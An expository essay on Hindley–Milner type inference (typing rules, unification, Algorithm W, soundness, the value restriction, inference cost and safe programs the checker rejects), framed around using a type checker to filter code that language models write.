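# Hindley–Milner type checking as a filter on code written by language models

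## What a type checker can and cannot decide about a program

A type checker reads a program's source code and decides, before the program runs, whether its operations fit the kinds of data they act on. The Hindley–Milner type system is at the core of the programming languages ML, OCaml, Haskell and Elm. Its checker works out every type without annotations, so programmers can leave types out of their code. The system is named after the logician Roger Hindley and the computer scientist Robin Milner, who reached the idea separately. Milner (1978) set out the theory behind the checker in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, after ML had relied on such a checker for nearly two years. He described it as "a valuable filter which traps a significant proportion of programming errors".

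People made those errors. Language models now write a great deal of code, and a Hindley–Milner checker can check it without annotations, tests or a trial run. Whether the checker is a good filter for that code depends first on what type checking can establish about a program.

### How a language model produces a program

A language model writes code as it writes any other text, one token at a time. A token is a character or short string of characters from a fixed vocabulary. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) describes the process as a loop. The model uses the prompt and the program so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the program. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

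A language model generates code without checking it against the rules of the programming language. Training on large amounts of code makes text that obeys the rules more probable, which is often enough, but there is no formal guarantee that the output will obey them. The mistakes are mostly type errors. When Mündler and colleagues had models write TypeScript, which is not a Hindley–Milner language, 94% of the compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket.

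*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) treats the compiler as a function that takes a finished text and returns yes or no, with an error message if the answer is no. The simplest filter uses only the yes or no: it checks each program after the model has generated all of it, then keeps or discards it.

### Types and type errors

A static type describes the values an expression can produce, as far as one can tell without running the code. In OCaml, `int` is the type of whole numbers, `string` the type of text, `int list` the type of lists of whole numbers, and `int list -> int` the type of functions that take such a list and return a whole number.

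```ocaml
let rec total prices =
  match prices with
  | [] -> 0
  | p :: rest -> p + total rest

let receipt prices = "Total: " ^ total prices
```

The function `total` adds up a list of prices. For the empty list it returns 0, and for any other list it adds the first price, `p`, to the total of the rest. Because `+` works only on whole numbers in OCaml, the checker infers that `total` has type `int list -> int`. The operator `^` joins two strings, but its right-hand side on the last line is a number. OCaml rejects the program because applying an operation to a kind of value it isn't defined for is a type error. Writing `string_of_int (total prices)` on the last line fixes the error, and `receipt` then has type `int list -> string`.

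Python does not check types before running a program, so the same mistake would appear only when somebody called `receipt`. A test that reached that line would also find it, but a single static check covers all runs on all inputs.

The type checker's guarantee covers only type errors. If the repaired program used `*` where `+` belongs, every type would stay the same and the checker would accept the program, but every receipt would show "Total: 0".

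The designer of a type system chooses which errors count as type errors. In the lecture slides *Type Safety*, division by zero and arithmetic overflow become type errors once the type system tracks the range of each number. OCaml's `int` type doesn't include a range. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) shows the result with a textbook factorial function. For the input 30, the Haskell version returns the correct 33-digit number, but the OCaml version returns 458793068007522304 because OCaml's integers have a fixed size and the product overflows. Both versions are well-typed, meaning that each language's type checker accepts its version.

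### Why no checker can be exact

No type checker for a general-purpose language can accept exactly those programs that never produce a type error in any run. The reason is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm solves this for all programs. If a perfect halting checker existed, one could write a program that runs the checker on its own source code and does the opposite of the verdict, looping forever if the verdict is "stops" and stopping if the verdict is "runs forever". Either verdict about this program would be wrong, so a perfect halting checker cannot exist.

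No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether running it will cause a type error. In a language without static checks, we can take any program that causes no type error and append a line that adds a number to a piece of text. The new program causes a type error exactly when the original finishes, so a perfect detector of type errors would solve the halting problem.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can decide from the code whether a program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others lack it. Rice added that special methods will exist for particular functions. The theorem rules out only a single method that judges every program correctly, and many programs are easy to judge.

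More capable verifiers face the same limit. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) applies Turing's argument to an AI system that verifies programs. Its proof uses a program that runs the system on the program's own code and then behaves contrary to the verdict, so a system that never errs cannot give a verdict on that program. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proved a similar limit for a gatekeeper that screens programs from an AI assistant, and found in simulations of 2.2 million random programs that contrived programs run into the limit far more than typical ones do.

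### Refusing some good programs

No automatic checker can always give an answer, catch every error it looks for, and accept every program free of those errors. Some checks don't always give an answer. Running a program can reveal an error, for example, but an hour without one doesn't prove that the next hour will be free of errors. Other checks are sometimes wrong, as when a test suite passes a faulty program or a second language model reviews the code and misses the fault. A third kind of checker always gives an answer and never passes a program that contains one of the errors it looks for, but it rejects some programs that would have run without error.

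Type systems take this last course. The university course chapter *Type Systems* shows how with a toy language that has only numbers, truth values, addition and "if". Its checker is a dozen or so lines long. A number has the integer type and a truth value has the Boolean type. An addition needs two integers. An "if" needs a Boolean condition and two branches of the same type. Among the chapter's sample programs is one that in OCaml would read

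```ocaml
if true then 7 else true
```

This program always returns 7. The checker rejects it, as OCaml's does, because one branch is a number and the other is a Boolean. A special rule could handle conditions that are just the literal `true`, but a condition can be any computation, and predicting the result in every case would require solving the halting problem.

The same example shows why Rice's theorem does not apply to type checking. The programs `7` and `if true then 7 else true` behave identically, yet the checker accepts the first and rejects the second. Whether a program is well-typed therefore depends on how it is written, while Rice's theorem covers only properties that any two programs with the same behaviour must share.

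### Expressiveness against legibility

Language designers face a trade-off between expressiveness and what one might call legibility. A language is expressive if it is easy to write many interesting programs in it, and legible if it is easy to establish many interesting facts about the programs people write in it. Legibility in this sense has little to do with readability. The most expressive languages will not be the most legible, though a badly designed language can be poor at both.

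An algorithm can decide whether two basic regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, match exactly the same strings. Perl's extended regular expressions can describe more sets of strings, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of them whether they match the same strings.

The trade-off between what a language can express and what can be decided about its programs is a rule of thumb, but Rice's theorem proves one case of it. If a language can express every computation, no general method can decide any non-trivial fact about what its programs compute. Hindley–Milner languages allow recursion and hence any computation, so their checkers cannot tell in general whether a program halts. They can, however, infer every type without annotations and guarantee that the programs they accept have no type errors at run time. This requires programmers to write in a style that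 inference can handle. An OCaml list, for instance, cannot hold both a number and a string unless the programmer first declares a type that covers both.

The designer faces a second trade-off in deciding how much the types can express. *Type Safety* describes a type checker as a theorem prover, since accepting a program amounts to proving a theorem about its behaviour. The more such theorems can express, the harder they are to prove. The type `int list -> int` is a simple theorem about `total` and easy to prove, but the faulty version with `*` satisfies it too.

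### Soundness, and two things called completeness

A type system is sound if every program it accepts is free of the errors it is meant to exclude. Milner wrote that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". If the checker gives an expression the type `int`, then running the expression produces an `int`, continues forever, or stops with an error outside the type system's scope, such as division by zero in OCaml. Milner proved soundness for a small functional language and noted that assignment to memory makes the proof harder. For a working language, the guarantee also requires that the code use no escape hatches, which are documented features that turn off some of the checking.

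Completeness is where people go astray, because the word has two meanings and Hindley–Milner has only one of the properties. It helps to keep the typing rules apart from the algorithm that enforces them, as the textbook chapter *Safety and Soundness* advises. The relations are then these:

algorithm accepts ⇔ the rules give the program a type ⇒ no type error in any run

Damas and Milner (1982) established the double arrow on the left in *Principal type-schemes for functional programs*. They showed, for the purely functional part of ML, that their Algorithm W finds only types that the rules allow, and that it finds a type whenever the rules give the program one. Urban and Nipkow (2008) later carried out both proofs in the proof checker Isabelle, in *Nominal Verification of Algorithm W*. The second property, completeness of inference, makes it decidable whether a program is well-typed, meaning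 that a procedure exists that always halts with a correct yes or no.

Hindley–Milner is sound, meaning that a program with a type never commits a type error. The converse, which is one sense of completeness, is false because some programs that never commit a type error have no type. Milner acknowledged that his system rejects certain useful expressions, including one that depends on applying a function to itself. By the argument from the halting problem, the converse must fail for every sound type system whose checker always halts, provided the underlying language can express any computation.

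Hindley–Milner inference is complete, but it does not accept every safe program. If a filter based on it rejects a program, that program has no type under the rules, and no better search through the same rules would find one. The rejection is only weak evidence that the program would have failed when run.

### The filter as a calculation

A user of the filter wants programs that do their task, and the absence of type errors is a means to that. A program is right if it does its task and wrong otherwise. Let p be the share of the model's programs that are right, r the share of wrong programs that the checker rejects, and s the share of right programs that it rejects. Rejected programs never run, which makes s awkward to measure. Such a program counts as right if it would have done its task with the check switched off.

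Of all submitted programs, a share p(1−s) is right and gets through, and a share (1−p)(1−r) is wrong and gets through. The share of accepted programs that are right is therefore

p(1−s) / [p(1−s) + (1−p)(1−r)]

In an invented example, a model submits 1,000 programs, of which 500 are correct. The checker rejects 40% of the wrong programs and 10% of the correct ones, so 300 wrong and 450 correct programs pass. The share of correct programs rises from 50% to 60% (450 of 750), but the checker has also rejected 50 correct programs.

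Filtering multiplies the odds that a program is right by (1−s)/(1−r), where s is the share of right programs the checker rejects and r is the share of wrong ones it rejects. Here that is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If r and s are equal, the check leaves the odds unchanged and only reduces the number of programs. A small s does little harm to quality, since the model can usually try again, so the benefit depends almost entirely on r.

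A sound checker rejects every program that would commit a type error, but r can still be small because a wrong program may contain no type error, like the receipt that always reads 0. The same checker can therefore have a high r for one author and a low r for another, depending on which mistakes each tends to make. If a model learns to avoid type errors while its other mistakes stay as common as before, p goes up and r goes down. The submissions improve, but a pass from the checker adds less to what we already knew about them.

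Evaluating the filter requires knowing both what acceptance by a Hindley–Milner checker proves about a program and how useful that proof is when a language model wrote the program.

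## How Hindley–Milner inference works

Hindley–Milner inference consists of a short list of typing rules, which define the types an expression can have, and an algorithm that finds a type the rules allow or shows that none exists. Damas (1984), in *Type Assignment in Programming Languages*, described ML as largely an untyped language whose types serve "as a filter". Types determine whether ML will run a program but do not affect what it computes.

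### Expressions and types

Damas and Milner worked with a language that has four kinds of expression:

- a variable, `x`
- an application, `e e′`, which applies the function `e` to the argument `e′`
- a function, `fun x → e`, with parameter `x` and body `e`
- a local definition, `let x = e in e′`, in which `x` stands for the value of `e` throughout `e′`

In this syntax, numbers, addition and list operations are variables whose types are known from the start. A function of three arguments takes the first and returns a function that takes the second, and so on, so `fun f g x → e` is short for `fun f → fun g → fun x → e`. Recursion needs one more known variable, an operator that takes a function's self-referential definition and returns the function. A top-level definition in an OCaml file is a `let` whose `e′` is the rest of the file.

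Hindley–Milner uses monotypes and type schemes. A monotype is a basic type such as `int`, a type variable such as a or b, or a larger type built from these with operators such as → and `list`. Damas and Milner reserve the word "monotype" for types without variables, but the wider use is now common. Arrows group to the right, so a → b → c means a → (b → c). A type scheme is a monotype with zero or more "for all" quantifiers in front. The identity function `fun x → x` has the type scheme ∀a. a → a, which OCaml prints as `'a -> 'a`. Its instances are the types we get by replacing every a with the same type, such as int → int or string → string, but not int → string.

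The quantifier in ∀a. a → a lets each use of the function have its own a. Without it, a stands for a single type that the checker has not yet worked out, and once a turns out to be `int`, it is `int` everywhere. Quantifiers can appear only at the front of a type, so (∀a. a → a) → int is not allowed. A function's parameter must therefore have a monotype, and lifting that restriction would make inference undecidable.

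### The typing rules

The notation A ⊢ e : σ means that e has the type scheme σ under the assumptions A, a list that gives a type scheme for each known variable. Below, τ and τ′ stand for monotypes, and "A, x : τ′" means A with x : τ′ added, replacing any earlier assumption about x.

| Rule | If | then |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | A contains x : σ | A ⊢ x : σ |
| Application | A ⊢ e : τ′ → τ and A ⊢ e′ : τ′ | A ⊢ e e′ : τ |
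| Function | A, x : τ′ ⊢ e : τ | A ⊢ fun x → e : τ′ → τ |
| Let | A ⊢ e : σ and A, x : σ ⊢ e′ : τ | A ⊢ let x = e in e′ : τ |
| Instantiation | A ⊢ e : σ and σ′ is an instance of σ | A ⊢ e : σ′ |
| Generalisation | A ⊢ e : σ and a does not occur free in A | A ⊢ e : ∀a. σ |

A variable has the type scheme that the assumptions give it. In an application, the argument must have exactly the function's parameter type, and the application has the function's result type. To type a function, we assume a monotype for the parameter and use that assumption to type the body. To type a `let`, we find a type scheme for the definition and use it to type the rest of the program. Instantiation picks a particular case of a type scheme, and generalisation adds a quantifier.

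A variable bound by `let` can have a different type at each use, whereas a function parameter has a single type throughout the function body. The expression `let i = fun x → x in i i` applies the identity function to itself. By the let rule, `i` has the scheme ∀a. a → a, so the `i` on the left can have the type (a → a) → (a → a) while the `i` on the right has the type a → a, and the result has type a → a. The expression `(fun i → i i) (fun x → x)` computes the same thing, but no rule gives it a type, because `i` is now a parameter whose single monotype would have to equal both τ and τ → τ′.

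The condition on generalisation (a must not occur free in A) stops the checker from generalising a type variable that appears in the type of a parameter still in scope. Take `fun x → let y = x in y`, which returns its argument. Inside the function, x has some type a, and so does y. If the checker could generalise the type of y to ∀a. a, y could take on any type b, and the whole function would have the type a → b, with no connection between argument and result. The checker would then accept the result of applying the function to 0 as a function, although at run time it is the number 0. *The Essence of ML Type Inference*, by Pottier and Rémy, uses an example of this kind to show that the type system is unsound without the condition.

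### Unification

The rules don't show how to find a type. To use the function rule, for example, one must already know the right type for the parameter. The algorithm instead gives the parameter a fresh type variable, one that occurs nowhere else, and works out later what it stands for. It does this by unification, which finds the most general substitution that makes two types equal. A substitution is a list of replacements such as a := int. J. A. Robinson published the method in 1965 for use in automated logic.

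Unification compares two types from the outside in:

1. If they are the same basic type or the same variable, there is nothing to do.
2. If one is a variable that does not occur inside the other, replace the variable by the other type everywhere.
3. If both are function types, unify their argument types, apply the resulting substitution to their result types, and unify those. Lists and pairs work the same way.
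4. In every other case, fail.

Unifying `a → int` with `string → b` gives `a := string` and `b := int`. Unifying `a → b` with `c → c` gives `a := c` and `b := c` and leaves `c` undetermined. Setting all three variables to `int` would also make the types equal, but it would needlessly restrict the program to integers. Robinson's algorithm always returns a most general solution, from which every other solution follows by further substitution.

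The condition in step 2 is called the occurs check. Suppose the checker has to unify a with a → b. Replacing a by a → b puts another a inside the new type, which needs replacing too, and so on forever. No finite type solves the equation, so unification fails. The checker rejects `fun x → x x` for this reason, because applying x to itself requires x's type a to equal a → b.

### Algorithm W

Algorithm W takes assumptions A and an expression, and either fails or returns a substitution together with a monotype. The substitution records what W has found out about type variables in A. There is one case for each kind of expression:

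1. For a variable x, look up its type scheme in A and put a fresh type variable in place of each quantified one. The substitution is empty.
2. For `fun x → e`, take a fresh variable b and run W on e with the extra assumption x : b. If this returns S and τ, the function has type S(b) → τ, and the substitution is S.
3. For `e1 e2`, run W on e1 under A to get S1 and τ1, then run it on e2 under S1(A) to get S2 and τ2. Take a fresh variable b and unify S2(τ1) with τ2 → b. If the unifier is V, the application has type V(b), and the substitution is S1 followed by S2 and then V.
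4. For `let x = e1 in e2`, run W on e1 to get S1 and τ1. Generalise τ1 by quantifying every type variable in it that does not occur free in S1(A). Then run W on e2 under S1(A), with x having that type scheme, to get S2 and τ2. The `let` has type τ2, and the substitution is S1 followed by S2.

(The 1982 printing has misprints in the last two cases, which are corrected here.)

W fails only if a variable has no assumption or a unification has no solution. Because each unification is as general as possible, W never needs to backtrack. As Pottier and Rémy explain, working compilers store types as linked structures in memory and update them in place when unification finds a new equation, rather than building and composing substitutions as the definition does.

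### Working out the type of function composition

The function `fun f g x → f (g x)` applies g to x and then f to the result. Algorithm W infers its type as follows, where t1, t2 and so on are fresh type variables.

| Expression | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `fun f → …` | assume a fresh type for f | f : t1 |
| `fun g → …` | assume a fresh type for g | g : t2 |
| `fun x → …` | assume a fresh type for x | x : t3 |
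| `g x` | unify t2 with t3 → t4 | t2 := t3 → t4, so `g x` : t4 |
| `f (g x)` | unify t1 with t4 → t5 | t1 := t4 → t5, so `f (g x)` : t5 |
| `fun x → f (g x)` | apply the function case | t3 → t5 |
| `fun g x → f (g x)` | apply the function case | (t3 → t4) → t3 → t5 |
| `fun f g x → f (g x)` | apply the function case | (t4 → t5) → (t3 → t4) → t3 → t5 |

Renaming t3, t4 and t5 to a, b and c gives the type (b → c) → (a → b) → a → c. If a `let` names the function `compose`, the checker quantifies all three variables, because none of them occurs free in the assumptions.

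Each later use of `compose` starts from a fresh copy of this type. The earlier function `total` has type int list → int, and `string_of_int` has type int → string, so checking `compose string_of_int total` unifies a with `int list`, b with `int` and c with `string`. The result is a function of type int list → string. In `compose total string_of_int`, the two functions are in the wrong order. `total` requires b to be `int list`, but `string_of_int` returns a `string`, so the checker rejects the program without needing any type annotations.

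### A sum that returns text for the empty list

The next function is supposed to add up a list of numbers, but it returns a piece of text when the list is empty.

```ocaml
let rec sum xs =
  match xs with
  | [] -> "0"
  | p :: rest -> p + sum rest
```

It needs two more rules, which extend the ones above. All branches of a `match` must have the same type, like the two branches of an `if`. A recursive function has a single monotype inside its own definition, as a parameter does.

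1. Assume `sum` : t1 and `xs` : t2.
2. Both patterns are list patterns, so t2 := t3 list. This gives `p` : t3 and `rest` : t3 list.
3. The first branch, `"0"`, has type `string`.
4. In the second branch, `+` has type int → int → int. Applying it to `p` means unifying int → int → int with t3 → t4. This gives t3 := int and t4 := int → int.
5. The call `sum rest` means unifying t1 with int list → t5, so t1 := int list → t5.
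6. Adding the result of that call to `p` means unifying int → int with t5 → t6, which gives t5 := int and t6 := int. The second branch has type `int`.
7. The two branches must agree, so the checker unifies `string` with `int`. Both are basic types, they differ, and neither contains a variable to replace. Unification fails, and the checker rejects the program.

The steps can come in a different order. If a checker ties the result type of `sum` to the first branch before it reads the second, `sum rest` already has type `string` at step 6, and the type error appears there instead. The program is rejected in either order, but the error message points to a different place. Neither message reliably locates the mistake, because the checker has found only that two parts of the program have incompatible types. The natural repair here is to change `"0"` to `0`, on a line that the checker that reports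 the error at step 6 would not have flagged.

### What the theorems guarantee

Milner proved two theorems in 1978. The first, the Semantic Soundness Theorem, is that if the rules give an expression type τ, and every variable it uses has a value of the type assumed for it, then the expression's value has type τ. Milner defined "going wrong" as producing a special value, "wrong", which stands for a failure detected at run time. This value has no type, so a well-typed program can never produce it. The second, the Syntactic Soundness Theorem, is that whenever Algorithm W succeeds, the types it has assigned obey the rules.

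Milner conjectured that W also finds a type whenever one exists, but had no simple proof. Damas and Milner confirmed the conjecture in 1982, and Damas wrote out the detailed proofs two years later. Their theorem applies to a complete program when the assumptions A have no free type variables. If the rules give an expression e any type scheme under A, then W succeeds on A and e and computes a principal type scheme. Every other type scheme for e under A is an instance of the principal one.

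The general version allows assumptions to contain open type variables, as they do in the middle of a program. If A′ comes from A by substitution and A′ ⊢ e : σ, then W succeeds on A and e and returns some S and τ. There is also a substitution R such that A′ = R(S(A)) and σ is an instance of R applied to the generalised form of τ. W's result is therefore general enough to cover every choice of types for the open variables under which e is well typed.

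Principal types allow a checker to process definitions one at a time. Once it has inferred a definition's principal type, it can keep only the type scheme and never recheck the code. If it instead assigned int → int to the identity function because the first use involved an integer, a later use on a string would fail even though the program was valid.

"No type errors at run time" rules out a definite list of failures. Milner's small language has two: applying something that isn't a function, and using something other than a truth value as the condition of an "if". A full language adds one for each built-in operation, such as adding an integer to a list or trying to read a number as if it were a memory cell. Pottier and Rémy call a program "stuck" when it has not finished but no rule of the language defines its next step, and they say a program goes wrong if it ever gets stuck.

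An endless loop always has a next step, so it is never stuck, and the guarantee does not rule it out. Milner's definitions even assign every type to a computation that never ends. The function `let rec loop x = loop x` accordingly has the type scheme ∀a b. a → b, which means its result can be given any type, although it never returns. The guarantee does not rule out exceptions either. The function that returns the first element of a list has type a list → a, and when the list is empty it raises an exception, which the language defines as a legitimate outcome.

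The guarantee also depends on the types the checker starts with. Pottier and Rémy note that soundness requires the type given to each built-in operation to match what the operation does. If somebody links in a library function written in C and declares the wrong type for it, the checker will accept programs that fail, but this does not contradict the theorem.

### Mutable cells and the value restriction

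The 1978 and 1982 theorems apply to a language in which a variable's value never changes. ML also has reference cells, places in memory whose contents can change. In OCaml, `ref e` creates a cell containing the value of `e`, `c := e` stores a new value in the cell `c`, and `!c` reads the current one. If the typing rules are left unchanged, these cells make the type system unsound.

```ocaml
let c = ref (fun x -> x) in
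c := (fun x -> x + 1);
!c true
```

The first line puts the identity function in a cell, so `ref (fun x -> x)` has type (a → a) ref. The type variable a does not appear in the assumptions, so the let rule gives `c` the type scheme ∀a. (a → a) ref. Each later use of `c` can then replace a with a different type. The second line uses `int` and stores a function that adds 1. The third line uses `bool`, reads the cell, and applies the stored function to `true`. Every step follows the typing rules, but the program tries to add 1 to a truth value when it runs.

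Generalisation causes the problem. It was harmless for the identity function, which works for every type. But here every use refers to the same cell, so a program can store a function in it at one type and read it back at another.

ML languages prevent this with the value restriction, under which a `let` generalises the type of its definition only if the definition is syntactically a value. Constants, variables, functions and data structures made up of values all count. Evaluating one of these cannot create a cell. `ref (fun x -> x)` is an application, so its type is not generalised, and `c` has the type (t → t) ref with a single t. The second line makes t equal to `int`. On the third line the checker must unify int → int with bool → t′, which fails because `int` and `bool` are different types.

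The restriction depends only on the form of the definition, so it also affects code that never uses a mutable cell. In OCaml, `let rev_all = List.map List.rev` defines a function that reverses each list in a list of lists. The right-hand side is an application, so `rev_all` works for only one element type, and its first use determines that type. Writing `let rev_all xss = List.map List.rev xss` makes the definition a function, so the checker generalises it. A programmer who knows the rule can fix this in seconds, but a filter that only accepts or rejects would reject a program that used the shorter version once for numbers and once for strings.

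### A checker with a machine-checked proof

A proof about Algorithm W leaves open whether the software that carries it out has bugs. CakeML is a dialect of ML whose developers have built a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program should. Tan, Owens and Kumar (2015), in *A Verified Type System for CakeML*, extended this work on the type checker. Its inference follows Algorithm W, and they proved three theorems about it in the proof assistant HOL4:

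- Every type that the checker infers is one that the typing rules allow.
- Every type that the rules allow is an instance of the one that the checker infers.
- A program that has a type under the rules never gets stuck when it runs.

The compiler depends on these results. For example, when a program calls a function, the machine code jumps to the function's address without checking that the value being called is a function.

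The second theorem, completeness, was new. An earlier version of CakeML had only the other two, so its developers could not prove that the interactive prompt never reported a type error for a definition that the rules allow. Their specification of the prompt therefore had to define "type error" as whatever the checker reported. A filter whose checker wrongly rejected such definitions would discard good programs without anybody noticing.

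Combining completeness with the value restriction required care. Tan and colleagues give the example of a function k that takes two arguments and returns the first, followed by the definition `val k_mono = ref (k 5)`. Since k ignores its second argument, `k 5` has type b → int for any b. The value restriction forbids generalising b, so if nothing else in the definition determines b, the definition has many possible types and no principal one. CakeML rejects such definitions, and its typing rules include an extra condition to match. This is stricter than safety requires, but it ensures that every well-typed definition has a principal type.

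The version they verified also does not support type annotations, and it allows quantified types only for top-level definitions. They expected local generalisation to make the completeness proof much harder and cited evidence that Haskell programmers seldom rely on it. An earlier proof of Algorithm W in the proof assistant Isabelle, by Wolfgang Naraschewski and Tobias Nipkow, covers local generalisation, but for a language without mutable cells. It also assumes that unification is correct, whereas CakeML's checker uses a unification algorithm that has its own proof.

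I take this as good evidence that a Hindley–Milner checker is simple enough to verify in full.

The theorems hold only for CakeML's checker, though, not for the OCaml and Haskell checkers, which handle many more language features.

### The cost of inference

Type inference takes time roughly proportional to the length of the program if the program has no `let` and the checker stores repeated parts of a type only once. With `let`, the time can grow exponentially. ML users believed for years that the time was roughly proportional to length for all programs, but Kanellakis and Mitchell (1989) showed in *Polymorphic unification and ML typing* that this was wrong.

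The following definitions show why.

```ocaml
let p0 = fun x -> (x, x)
let p1 = fun y -> p0 (p0 y)
let p2 = fun y -> p1 (p1 y)
let p3 = fun y -> p2 (p2 y)
```

The function `p0` turns a value of type a into a pair of type a × a, which contains two copies of a. In `p1`, the inner call produces a × a and the outer call pairs that with itself, giving (a × a) × (a × a), which contains four copies. In general, if the result type of `pn` contains L copies of a, the inner call in `p(n+1)` produces a type with L copies, and the outer call repeats that type L times. Each step therefore squares the number of copies. The number starts at 2, so the result type of `pn` contains 2^(2^n) copies of a.

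| Function | Copies of a in the printed result type | Pairs to store if repeated parts are shared |
|---|---|---|
| p0 | 2 | 1 |
| p1 | 4 | 2 |
| p2 | 16 | 4 |
| p3 | 256 | 8 |
| p4 | 65,536 | 16 |
| p5 | 4,294,967,296 | 32 |

This depends on the let rule, because the two uses of pn inside p(n+1) have different types. The two halves of each pair are identical, so the checker can store them once, which saves a great deal of space. But even this shared form doubles in size with every line, and at p30, after 31 short lines of code, it has about a billion pairs.

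Mairson (1990), in *Deciding ML Typability is Complete for Deterministic Exponential Time*, applied the equivalent of p4 to the identity function on a Sun workstation. The computation took over two minutes of processor time and 60 megabytes of memory, and had printed 173 pages of type when Mairson stopped it.

Mairson proved that any algorithm for deciding whether an ML program is well-typed takes exponential time in the worst case, even if, like a filter, it only has to answer yes or no and never prints the types. The proof takes any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can finish in exponential time, and translates it into a fairly short ML program that is well-typed exactly when the machine accepts its input. Truth values become types in which two type variables are either forced to be equal or not, and unification carries out the logical operations.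 Applying a function twice by name, as p(n+1) does, lets a few lines of code repeat the machine's basic step exponentially many times. At the end, the program computes a truth value that is true if the machine has rejected its input, and applies it to two arguments whose types cannot be made equal. Only "true" forces those types to be equal, so the program has a type error exactly when the machine rejects.

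Kanellakis and Mitchell had already shown that the problem can be solved in exponential time, so this result makes it complete for deterministic exponential time, meaning that it belongs to that class and is as hard as any problem in it. Some problems in the class provably have no polynomial-time solution, so this one has none either.

*Unification and ML Type Reconstruction* (Kanellakis, Mairson and Mitchell, 1990) contrasts its exponential bounds with the experience that type inference does not slow compilation much on ordinary programs. Pottier and Rémy explain that types usually stay small, partly because a declared type gives a large structure a short name, and that programmers rarely nest `let` definitions deeply inside the definitions of other `let`s. *A Logical Algorithm for ML Type Inference* (McAllester, 2003) shows that for programs whose types stay within fixed limits of complexity,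 inference takes time at most proportional to nα(n) + dn, where n is the length of the program, d measures the nesting, and α(n) grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any program that could exist. If d is small, this is very nearly proportional to n.

Measured compile times are consistent with this, although most of the available figures are developers' remarks about their own machines. One developer compiled 10,000 lines of OCaml to native code in 2.3 seconds. Another reported slightly more than a minute for a project of 168,457 lines, and a third reported 33 seconds for about 33,000 lines. These rates range from 1,000 to a little over 4,000 lines per second and include the whole compilation, not only type checking. At those rates, a 100-line program compiles in a tenth of a second or less, not counting the compiler's startup time.

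Type checking can be slow even on code that nobody designed to be slow. In the OCaml forum thread *Scaling factors when compiling mutually recursive definitions*, a user's program with about 10,000 mutually recursive definitions took about 20 seconds to compile to bytecode with OCaml 5.2, and most of that was type checking. Another thread, *Typechecking module takes time quadratic in the number of submodules*, has a test script for OCaml 5.5.0 in which a one-line file refers to a single submodule of a larger file. The time to check the one-line file grows with the square of the number of submodules in the larger one. This has to do with OCaml's module system rather than Algorithm W, but it still makes a type-checking filter slower.

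Mairson concluded that one cannot set a reasonable upper bound in advance on the work of type checking. A filter that checks thousands of programs unsupervised therefore needs a time limit, and preferably a memory limit too. The filter remains sound, since it still accepts only programs that the checker has accepted. Inference is no longer complete, because a program whose check runs out of time may be well-typed. A ten-second limit would be generous for nearly anything a model writes in one go, but it would have rejected the program with 10,000 definitions, which compiled without errors.

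## Programs refused to keep inference decidable

Hindley–Milner inference needs no annotations because the type system has two restrictions, which Vytiniotis (2016) sets out in *Practical Type Inference for First-Class Polymorphism*. Quantifiers appear only at the front of a type, and only a type without quantifiers can replace a quantified variable. Most code satisfies both restrictions. The checker rejects code that violates either one, even if it would be safe to run, and this adds to s, the share of correct programs that the filter rejects.

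### Safe programs that fail the check

The smallest example passes a function as an argument and uses it at two types.

```ocaml
let accepted = let f = fun x -> x in (f true, f 'c')
let refused = (fun f -> (f true, f 'c')) (fun x -> x)
```

Both lines describe the same pair, but only the `let` makes `f` polymorphic. In the second line, `f true` fixes the argument type of `f` as `bool`, so `f 'c'` fails.

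In practice, the type checker often rejects the program later, at a call. The following function, adapted from the chapter *Polymorphism and its limitations* in the OCaml manual, averages some measurement of two things.

```ocaml
let average f x y = (f x + f y) / 2
let n = average List.length [1; 2] ["a"]
```

The checker accepts `average`, but with the type `('a -> int) -> 'a -> 'a -> int`, which forces x and y to have the same type. The call on the next line therefore fails, although `List.length` works on any list. The traditional rewrite wraps the function in a record whose field has a quantified type:

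```ocaml
type measure = { f : 'a. 'a list -> int }
let average m x y = (m.f x + m.f y) / 2
let n = average { f = List.length } [1; 2] ["a"]
```

Here `'a.` is OCaml's notation for ∀a. *Release of OCaml 5.5.0* (OCaml, 2026) announced that programmers can now put the quantified type on the parameter itself, as in `let average (f : 'a. 'a list -> int) x y = ...`, instead of using a record. In the forum thread *OCaml 5.5 Polymorphic functions as function arguments*, a user tried to remove a record this way and failed, because optional parameters cannot be polymorphic. Code that stores such a function or passes it around like any other value also still needs the record.

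The same restriction can affect recursion. The type below describes lists nested to a uniform depth, because each `Nested` adds one level of list to every element.

```ocaml
type 'a nested = List of 'a list | Nested of 'a list nested

let rec depth = function
  | List _ -> 1
  | Nested n -> 1 + depth n
```

The checker gives `depth` a single type inside its own definition. Its parameter has type `'a nested`, but the recursive call passes an `'a list nested`, so the checker would have to make `'a` equal to `'a list`, which the occurs check forbids. Calling a function at a new type inside its own definition is called polymorphic recursion, and the accepted version states the quantified type: `let rec depth : 'a. 'a nested -> int = function ...`. Before OCaml 3.12 introduced this notation, programmers needed tricks with recursive modules or records, according to Jane Street's *Ensuring that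 a function is polymorphic in Ocaml 3.12*. Declaring `Nested of 'a nested list` instead lets ordinary recursion work without the annotation, but the type no longer guarantees that all the lists have the same depth.

Types like this have practical uses. *Practical Type Inference for Polymorphic Recursion* (Vasconcellos, Figueiredo and Camarão, 2003) gives a sequence type in which each element after the first is a pair of values of the previous element's type, so a program can count n items in about log n steps.

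A list of mixed types, such as `[1; "two"]`, needs a declared type with a label for each case.

```ocaml
type item = Number of int | Text of string
let items = [Number 1; Text "two"]
let show = function Number n -> string_of_int n | Text s -> s
```

This works only for element types the programmer knows in advance, so a Python function that prints a list of anything has no direct counterpart under Hindley–Milner.

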